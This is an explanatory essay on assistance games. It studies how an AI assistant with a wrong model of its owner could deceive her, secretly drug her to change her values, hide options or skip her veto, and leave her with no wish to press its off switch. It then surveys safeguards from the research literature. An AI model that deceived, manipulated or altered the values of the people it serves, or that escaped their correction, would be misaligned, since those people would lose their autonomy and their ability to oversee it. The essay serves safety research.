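Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the human loves or hates manipulation, and has three houses to build. It expects a score of 24 from three honest houses. If it makes the first one deceptive, it expects 5.5 from that house. It also expects a 50% chance that she will approve, in which case it would score 22 from two more deceptive houses. Otherwise, it would score 16 from two honest ones. The expected total is 24.5, so it deceives her. She approves because she cannot see the flaws. The assistant becomes certain that she loves manipulation and deceives her twice more. If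 she actually hates it, she has lost 300 points.

The prior was fair and included the truth, so the error comes entirely from the human model. If the assistant knew that both kinds of owner approve, it would learn nothing from the owner's approval. It would value a deceptive house at −44.5 and build honestly. The tea case has the same structure if the assistant believes that an owner who minded being drugged would still say so afterwards.

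Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may classify people's irrationalities as values and then optimise for them. Researchers have tried to correct for false beliefs, biases and other imperfections when they infer rewards. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that much of this work still assumes that a person's policy is fixed over time. A drug that changes how someone acts violates that assumption.

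An assistant that takes the owner to be more rational doesn't always give her refusal more weight, either. Lazarski and Fisac show that their limit on what a robot can infer applies whenever the best actions for one goal are a subset of the best actions for another. Suppose refusing is the only good move for an averse owner, while an owner who doesn't mind has no reason to prefer refusing to keeping quiet. One refusal then raises the assistant's belief that she is averse from 5 per cent to at most 9.5 per cent, still short of the 13 per cent or so that protected her in the earlier calculation.

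Some errors about rationality are harmless. Milli and colleagues prove that if a person is Boltzmann-rational, a robot that acts on the best-fitting θ does the same thing whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate of θ and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The result fails for a robot that also weighs the person's orders against a prior, as an assistance game requires, because β then determines how much the orders count. It also doesn't cover the house example, where the assistant was wrong about the kind of mistake the person makes, not just how often she makes it.

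### When a correct assistant interferes

Even an assistant with the right prior and human model may hide things from the person it serves. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) identify three incentives to do so. The first is that a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses better when she knows less, as in the example of the hidden light meter. They prove that for every positive β there is a game in which the assistant's best policy is to interfere with what she sees, even though neither player has private information.

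The second incentive arises when the assistant knows something that it cannot tell her. Suppose she wants to install a program that comes in ten versions, and she sees a list of those available. The assistant knows which ones work with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. It does best to hide the versions that won't work, and every optimal pair of policies for this game involves hiding.

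The third incentive is to learn her preferences. When she chooses between two similar computers, the assistant learns nothing about whether she would prefer a very different kind. If it makes one of them look like that different kind, it learns from her choice what she would want later, when she really has that option.

These results have limits that favour the defenders. If the assistant can send her unlimited messages without penalty, it no longer needs to hide the versions. And if she knows the assistant's whole policy, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because she can infer which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this wider sense, where interference means that the assistant's overall policy leaves her less informed. But that result assumes the human plays optimally, so it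 does not cover a Boltzmann-rational person or someone who picks whatever looks best at the moment.

Emmons and colleagues measured the trade-off with simulated shoppers, running 30,000 trials for each setting. Each of five products was worth the sum of two qualities that varied randomly between 0 and 1. The shopper saw one quality of every product, while the assistant saw the other quality of two products and could hide any products. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more rational, hiding products destroyed more useful information.

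The extreme cases can be calculated directly. If the assistant leaves a shopper only the product it thinks best, she averages 1.21 however she chooses. With everything in view, she averages 1.00 if she picks at random and 1.33 if she always picks the best product she can see. An assistant that mistook the second kind of shopper for the first would therefore take away her choice and lower her average by about 0.12 points. Hiding a product is much milder than drugging someone, but in both cases an assistant that thinks its owner has poor judgement has a reason to bypass that judgement.

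Private information also weakens deference. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a rational human who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits one of them, and only the assistant knows which. Each of the four combinations is equally likely:

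| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she does best to say no on the old system and yes on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The best arrangement therefore takes away her veto in half the cases, even though the assistant shares her goal exactly and she makes no mistakes.

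Giving people more information does not reliably restore their veto. In a variant with three operating systems, Garber and colleagues find that the assistant asks less often when the human knows her exact version, because she can then decide better when it does ask. A limited channel for messages can also make the assistant defer less. But if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is always an optimal arrangement in which it asks every time.

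Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff in such a game may not include everything the human wants. An assistant that knew far more than its owner about drugs could have the same kind of reason not to consult her. The shared payoff would rule this out only if it were lower when she had no say.

### The model of the user in a working assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant shows what the designers of such a system specify. The state contains the blocks in a small grid, the players' positions and what they are carrying. The goal houses come from an existing collection. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

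The human model took more work. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping. They then compared several ways of predicting what a builder does:

| Model of the builder | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A planner that builds as well as it can (AlphaZero) | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded people | 9% | 71% |
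| Imitation combined with planning | 26% | 91% |
| The real people | 25% | 95% |

The planner, which comes closest to treating people as rational, was far faster than real people and predicted their individual actions badly. The combined model produced an assistant that new participants rated 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. So a human model can be useful without being exact, at least when people are building houses and a mistake affects only a few blocks.

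Each of these models predicts the builder's actions from the goal and what has happened in the grid, and none has a variable for the builder's mind that an assistant could change. The system's success is therefore not evidence about whether an assistant would tamper with human values.

It does give a small example of a motive that designers can create by accident. To reduce noise in training, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding a different assistant only for its own correct blocks, not for the builder's. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

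They also outline how the method might apply to chatbots. The actions would be messages, and the goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that failed but persuaded the user to be satisfied would still score badly, which is an improvement on training by user ratings. But the state would consist only of the messages so far. If the assistant completed the task and also changed what the user valued, the judge would have no basis for lowering the score unless the description mentioned that change.

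### Why tampering errors confirm themselves

Most of an assistant's mistakes produce evidence that it was wrong. If it plants roses for an owner who wants vegetables, she complains the next morning and it digs them up. But if it mistakenly gives her a drug that changes her values, she now likes the result and doesn't complain, so the assistant doesn't get that evidence.

Suppose the owner is averse to the drug, but the assistant gives it to her because it thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she is. It expects averse owners to praise the result one day in ten, and other owners to praise it nine days in ten. In fact, the drug makes every owner praise the result every day. After three days of praise, the assistant puts the chance that she was averse at less than one in ten thousand, and each further day makes it more confident in this false belief.

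*Epistemic Traps* (2026) gives a general model of this kind of loop. An agent considers a set of theories about the world, none of which is right. Its actions determine what data it sees. It adopts the theory that best fits those data, then chooses the action that is best under that theory. If the action produces more data that fit the same theory, the agent has no reason to change course, so it can keep acting on a wrong theory even if it reasons correctly at each step.

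With a correct human model, the assistant ignores the praise and its estimate stays at 5 per cent, but the complaint is still lost. It can still learn from what she said or wrote before the tea and from people who knew her, but it can no longer learn by asking her, which is how the assistant in an assistance game normally corrects its mistakes.

The off switch fails at the same point. It protects the owner only if she wants to press it when something has gone wrong, and once the assistant has drugged her, she no longer wants to. Carey's faulty robot ignores the switch, but a faulty assistant that has drugged its owner doesn't need to, because she won't press it.

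Some changes also cannot be undone. A drug's effects may fade once the assistant stops giving it, as they did with dopamine agonists. But surgery may be permanent, and nobody knows how to reverse the effects of a conversation that has changed someone's goals. Even a reversible change will remain if nobody wants to reverse it, and here the owner doesn't want to and the assistant has seen no evidence that it should.

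### How narrow the safety margins are

If Shah's warning about small errors in the human model is right, assistance games may have very narrow safety margins. But he also doubted that a small error would lead to catastrophe so easily. He pointed out that there is a great deal of evidence that people do not want to be murdered, and that only an odd error would make an assistant overlook all of it. When someone replied that inferring values from goal-directed actions alone would be very sensitive to the human model, Shah agreed, but answered that people can also say what they think is terrible.

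Formal work supports both the worry and the doubt. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves a pessimistic result. When actions vary continuously, for any set of observed actions, a human could behave arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still have a true θ so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. But the proof requires changing the human's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which real biases are unlikely to do.

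Their second result is more hopeful. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one and $D$ the average divergence between how the person really behaves and how the model says she behaves. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The constant $c$ must be positive, which roughly means that behaviour responds to θ in a regular way. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the human model were harmless in simulated grids and in a game about landing a spacecraft, including with data from real players.

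Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less reassured, because two values of θ can be close together and still rank everything in opposite ways. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 on contentment are almost equal, but the first rewards making the owner content and the second rewards making her miserable. They measure error by how differently two reward functions rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, when in most real cases several do.

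The hopeful result is least useful in cases of tampering. After the tea, the owner praises bare earth whatever her θ is. Because her behaviour no longer depends on θ, the constant $c$ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error. The formula could still apply to what she did before the tea, if the assistant relies on that evidence.

The margin also depends on the change. The tea scores 26 points below the garden, so an assistant would prefer the tea only if it misjudged their relative value by more than that. If the owner's objection to the weeding drug is worth 3 points, a secret dose scores 5 and the garden alone scores 6, so an error of just over 1 point is enough to make the assistant prefer the secret dose. Shah's example of murder is like the tea, because people have expressed their horror of murder in so many ways that an assistant with a moderately wrong human model should still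 get the ranking right.

A capable assistant, however, will consider many ways to tamper. Suppose it can think of 1,000 methods, each really worth −20. Suppose also that it misjudges each one independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. The chance that any particular method looks better than the garden is about 1 in 1,700. The chance that at least one does is about 44 per cent, and the assistant picks whichever option looks best. Real errors would not be independent, and an assistant that knew it made such errors could allow for them. But the calculation shows that a margin large enough for any single plan can be too small when the assistant searches through many.

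## Safeguards that do not depend on learning the objection

An assistant may misjudge how much its owner objects to having her values changed. Some researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that work regardless of what the assistant believes about her, by changing what it is rewarded for or what it is able to do.

Three cases are useful for testing these safeguards. The drug in the tea leaves the yard bare, and the owner rates a bare yard at 0 before she drinks the tea and at 10 afterwards. The weeding drug raises the value of her garden from 6 to 8. The medicine for craving is a treatment she wants, so a safeguard that keeps it from her does harm. The safeguards have to work even if the assistant never learns that she objects to tampering, so the scores below leave out her objection unless the text mentions it.

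### Removing the credit for changes in the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, divide the world into a robust part, such as the yard, and a delicate part, such as the owner's tastes. A delicate part is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. They do not try to rank tastes. Instead, they score each action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

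This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows policy π afterwards, while the delicate part $Z$ develops as it would have after a default action $\bar a$. In a causal diagram, the method deletes every arrow from the agent's choices into the delicate part.

In the paper's example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate calculates the value of the short path as if the person would still be there after the push, so it takes the long one.

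In the garden example, this method scores the tea by the tastes the owner would have had without it, so the bare yard is worth 0 and the garden 6. It also removes the reason to use the weeding drug, because that drug improves the garden only by changing her mind. A fixed θ alone did not remove that reason when she was indifferent to tampering.

However, deleting the arrows makes the assistant ignore harmful effects on her mind as well as beneficial ones. Suppose one fertiliser gives her a garden worth 6, and another gives her a garden worth 6.5 but has fumes that leave her apathetic. The path-specific assistant picks the second because it ignores what the fumes do to her. It has no reason either to change her mind or to avoid changing it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be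 bad.

The test used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

The agent may also take advantage of changes it did not intend. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent in the example takes the short path. Similarly, if a neighbour's assistant drugged the owner, an assistant that holds her tastes fixed at their current state would serve her new tastes.

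The medicine for craving fails the test because its whole benefit comes through her brain, so the assistant gets no credit for it. The designers could leave craving out of the delicate part, but the assistant would then gain from removing the craving by any means, including dosing her secretly. Only her objection to secret dosing would stop the assistant, and it would have to learn of that objection.

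The designers also need a causal model, because beyond a single step no experiment can measure the score directly. Nobody can give the owner the tea and then observe what would have happened if her mind had developed without it. Farquhar and colleagues calculate such outcomes in simulation. They show that counterfactual learning, in which the assistant builds what she would have asked for under a safe policy, is a special case of their approach.

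### Penalising shifts in preference

A less drastic method gives credit for pleasing the person as she now is, but also asks what other versions of her would have thought. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the item she chooses as another list $x_t$. The product $u_t^\top x_t$ is her engagement. They train the recommender to maximise

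$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1\, u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2\, (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t\Big)\right]$$

The second term scores the same items by her initial preferences. The third scores them by the preferences she would have developed under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much these two terms count.

In their simulation, people's choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, so a recommender could gain by moving users there. With both weights equal to 1, the average totals were:

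| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-sighted recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would not originally have valued. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30 per cent. The penalised recommenders' higher sum is weak evidence that users were better off, because the experimenters trained those recommenders to maximise it.

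A real company could not see its users' preferences and would have to infer them from clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained two long-sighted recommenders on a model learned this way. The penalised recommender had a true score of 15.52, and the unpenalised, manipulative one had 3.36. The learned model ranked them correctly but estimated the manipulative recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Learning the model also required an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which is the same kind of human model that an assistance game needs.

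With these weights, the garden scores 6 on each of the three terms, for a total of 18. The tea scores 10 on the first term and 0 on the other two, so the assistant builds the garden. But a drug that made her rate the bare yard at 20 would outscore the garden. The weeding drug also outscores it, with a total of 24, because her unaltered self would like a tidier garden too. The penalty measures whether an unaltered owner would have liked the results, not how much the assistant has altered her.

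Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the alteration itself. They compare her expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, using some measure of distance $d$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Tight enough limits rule out both drugs and also keep the assistant from praising bare ground for ten years. If each year of praise moves her one unit from the baseline, a cap of three units stops the assistant after the third year. The formula limits the gap from the baseline at every moment, so going slowly does not get around it, although Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. But comparing averages leaves a loophole, because an assistant that tossed a coin to decide whether to make her love bare earth or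 loathe it could leave her expected preferences unchanged.

The medicine fails again if the baseline is no treatment, because she would have kept craving drink. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction. They let the baseline vary with the setting, so a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. For craving, the baseline could be a good doctor. The medicine would then use none of the budget, but only because the designers had already decided that a good doctor would prescribe it.

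### Comparing the assistant with one that does nothing

Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives for people with changing values, three of which use inaction as the baseline. Here $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ is again the total reward of policy $\pi$ when every step is scored using $\theta$.

| Objective | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Natural shifts | Maximise $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_0)\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t)\big]$ |
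| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)\big]$, provided the person's values develop exactly as under $\pi_0$ |
| Unambiguous desirability | Choose only policies with $V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_0)$ for every reachable θ |

The natural-shifts objective judges each step by the values the person would have had at that point without the assistant, so it doesn't lock in whatever they believed at the start. If Bob arrives as a conspiracy theorist, the system shows him conspiracy theories one more time, because he would have believed them at that step anyway, and then lets him recover. The tea gains no points, since an owner left alone would still want a garden. But the weeding drug still gains 2 points, and Derek's assistant still pushes him into poetry, because his ambition would have lasted without the assistant.

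Constrained real-time reward rules out both drugs, whatever they would gain. It also rules out the garden if growing tomatoes would make the owner like them more than she otherwise would have. It forbids the medicine even if she begs for it, unless she would have stopped craving drink without the assistant's help. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues considered, the only policy that satisfied this rule was to do nothing.

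Unambiguous desirability looks more promising because it allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. The full proposal, called ParetoUD, picks a policy that passes this test. It chooses one such that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

The difficulty is that "reachable" values include ones the assistant could give the owner but never does. Suppose the owner, if drugged, would rate bare earth, the result of inaction, at 10 and a garden at 3. The assistant could drug her, so these ratings count, and it is not allowed to build the garden. As it gains more ways of changing people, more versions of the owner have to agree, and an assistant that could give her any values might not be allowed to act at all.

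The rule doesn't reliably stop the tea either. Whether or not she drinks it, her undrugged self rates the bare yard at 0 and her drugged self rates it at 10. Unless some version of her minds the tampering, the tea is no worse than doing nothing, so the rule allows it. Under the same rule, the medicine needs the approval of the drinker at the height of her craving.

Kanwal and Tran expect that following this rule would often mean doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that designers should perhaps reconsider building a system that has no unambiguously good actions available.

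### Planning less far ahead

Changing someone's values often increases the assistant's reward only later, so designers could prevent the assistant from counting later rewards. In the extreme version, called myopic reward, the assistant picks the action with the highest $R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$ at each step and ignores everything after it.

Suppose the assistant scores each season by the owner's values at its start. Without her objection, the tea scores 0 in the first season and 10 in each later one, while the garden scores 6 every season. The garden leads 12 to 10 after two seasons but trails 18 to 20 after three. A two-season horizon therefore protects her, but it also gives the assistant no reason to plant an apple tree that takes four years to fruit. If she instead rates the yard at the end of each season, even a one-season horizon is too long, because the drug works in an afternoon.

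A short planning horizon can also give a system a reason to influence people. Suppose a good article earns 2 every day, while clickbait earns 3 on the first day and makes everything afterwards earn 0. A recommender that plans one day ahead chooses clickbait. One that plans two days ahead starts with a good article, because it expects at least 4 from doing so and only 3 from starting with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. In the simulation that tested the preference penalty, the short-sighted recommender without the penalty moved users' tastes in the same direction as the long-sighted one, though less strongly.

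An assistant that planned only one week ahead would also advise against the medicine if taking it made the owner ill for two weeks before the craving lifted.

### Increasing what a person can do

An assistant could also avoid the question of what the owner wants and simply give her more control over what happens. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, do this by adding a measure of the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

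$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec{A}_T \mid s)} I(\vec{A}_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which here measures how much the state after $T$ steps, $S_T$, depends on the person's actions, $\vec{A}_T$. The maximum is over every way she could choose those actions. Someone who can reliably reach any of eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits, while someone whose actions make no difference has 0.

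Du and colleagues tested this with a simulated person trapped in the middle of a grid by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
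| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on the person's goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave them no new evidence. The empowering assistant did not rely on a list of goals that could be wrong, but it was slower.

In the garden, such an assistant would clear the rubble, lay a water pipe and fetch tools and seed, then let the owner plant what she liked. It would have no reason to give her the tea or to avoid giving it, because empowerment covers everything she could do if she tried, and the tea only stops her from wanting to. A stimulant that let her dig for longer would increase her empowerment, so the assistant would have a reason to slip her one. It would gain nothing by giving her the medicine for craving if she could physically do all the same things without it.

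Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure instead how well a person could achieve a wide range of possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

$C_h^g(s)$ is the chance that person $h$ would achieve goal $g$ if she had it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable control counts for more. With the suggested value of 2, one certain goal adds 1 to the sum, while two goals with a 50% chance each add only 0.5 in total. The measure allows for human weaknesses, so it can include the disruption that craving causes to her plans and the benefit of the medicine. But a secret dose scores the same as an open one unless being asked is part of one of the goals.

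Whether it counts the tea as a loss depends on which goals the designers include. Suppose the owner can be sure of achieving any of eight goals, and four of them require her to go on loving gardens. A drug that permanently ends that love reduces her power from 3 bits to 2, because only four goals remain achievable. If all eight goals concern only the yard, her power can stay at 3 bits, because the formula does not depend on which goal she actually has. Kanwal and Tran similarly argue that preserving someone's options requires considering how her beliefs and preferences may develop, as well as the world around her.

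This approach is attractive because the assistant needs no prior over the person's actual goals. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham avoid learning those goals because people's preferences change and behaviour does not reveal them uniquely. But their method still needs part of a human model, a prediction of how someone with each possible goal would act.

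*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. The assistant completes only text that a language model can easily predict, such as boilerplate, and leaves the important design decisions to the person. A gardening assistant might similarly dig the holes after the owner marks where they should go.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that helping one person may reduce what others can do. Heitzig and Potham respond by giving the most weight to those with the least power when combining everyone's power.

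### Forbidding certain acts

The simplest safeguard takes some actions away. If $F$ is the set of forbidden acts, the assistant solves

$$\max_{\pi^R} J(\pi^H, \pi^R) \quad \text{subject to } a^R_t \notin F \text{ at every step}$$

Restricting an assistant's actions protects the owner even if the assistant is certain she doesn't mind being drugged. Carroll, Chan and colleagues list such restrictions as one way to remove a system's incentive to manipulate people.

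A ban on giving the owner any drug without her informed consent does well on all three cases, because it blocks the tea and the weeding drug but allows the medicine. The designers can borrow much of what they need from medicine and law, which already have working definitions of drugs and consent. But the ban gives the assistant a reason to obtain a "yes", and it doesn't cover a conversation that changes her goals.

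Adding manipulation to the list would require defining it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that existing definitions draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but that researchers have not agreed on a definition or found reliable ways to measure manipulation. Even covertness is hard to test, because asking people whether a system tried to change their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

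*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) suggests hard-coding limits on how far an AI system may influence people's values. In the paper's simulations, an AI system could change those values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A limit on influence could cover such changes, which a ban on drugs and surgery would not. But somebody would have to measure the owner's values and separate the assistant's effect on them from everyone else's.

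Mitelut and colleagues also argue that preserving people's agency, meaning their power to control their own futures, should be a separate objective and not just one of the preferences the system learns. They expect AI systems to take over more of the work of judging how actions will affect that agency. This safeguard would then also depend on the assistant's model of people, but the assistant would use it to predict effects on their agency rather than to learn their preferences.

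A ban leaves the incentive to tamper in place, so Russell's loophole principle applies to it. A path-specific objective removes the incentive but still allows careless side effects. Using both would address some of the weaknesses of each. For example, the designers could forbid fertilisers with harmful fumes and rely on the path-specific objective to remove the AI's incentive to use drugs they had never heard of.

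### How much the designers still have to specify

None of these safeguards spares the designers from making decisions about the person:

| Safeguard | What the designers must specify |
| --- | --- |
| Path-specific objective | Which parts of her are delicate, what causes what, and the default action |
| Limits on preference shifts | How to infer her preferences, which changes are safe, and how much other change to allow |
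| Comparison with inaction | What doing nothing means, and how her values would develop or which ones she could come to have |
| Short horizon | How long each step lasts and how many steps count |
| Empowerment | Which goals or outcomes count, and what she is able to do |
| Prohibition | Which acts it covers, and any exceptions for consent |

Some of these methods clearly require less work from designers than writing a full prior and human model. Designers can mark the owner's tastes as delicate without knowing what they are or how much she would mind losing them, and they can forbid secret drugging without knowing anything about her.

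Other methods save less work. Unambiguous desirability requires the reward function of every person she could become, which may be harder to supply than a prior over her current reward function. The preference penalty requires a model of how people choose. Even the simplest methods need somebody to assign a reward for the garden, so they replace only the part of an assistance game that guards against tampering.

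Deciding what counts as the owner's values is also hard. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that there may be no clean boundary between a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system itself. If the designers treat her beliefs as delicate, the assistant gets no credit for teaching her to prune roses, but if they don't, it may gain by deceiving her about the roses.

"Doing nothing" is no clearer. If the assistant already runs the irrigation, it might mean continuing to water the plants or letting them die. Once someone has had an assistant for ten years, nobody can say with confidence what that person would have valued without it. Carroll and colleagues assume that a do-nothing action exists and advise more caution when that action is hard to define.

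These choices help explain why all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues studied either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful. Any rule based only on how far the owner's mind departs from a baseline cannot distinguish the tea from the medicine, or Bob's conspiracy theories from Diana's exercise. The ban on drugs without consent can distinguish the tea from the medicine because its designers made it depend on how the change came about as well.

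The eight objectives do not include empowerment or prohibitions, and Carroll and colleagues do not claim to prove that no acceptable rule exists. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose values should count when someone changes.
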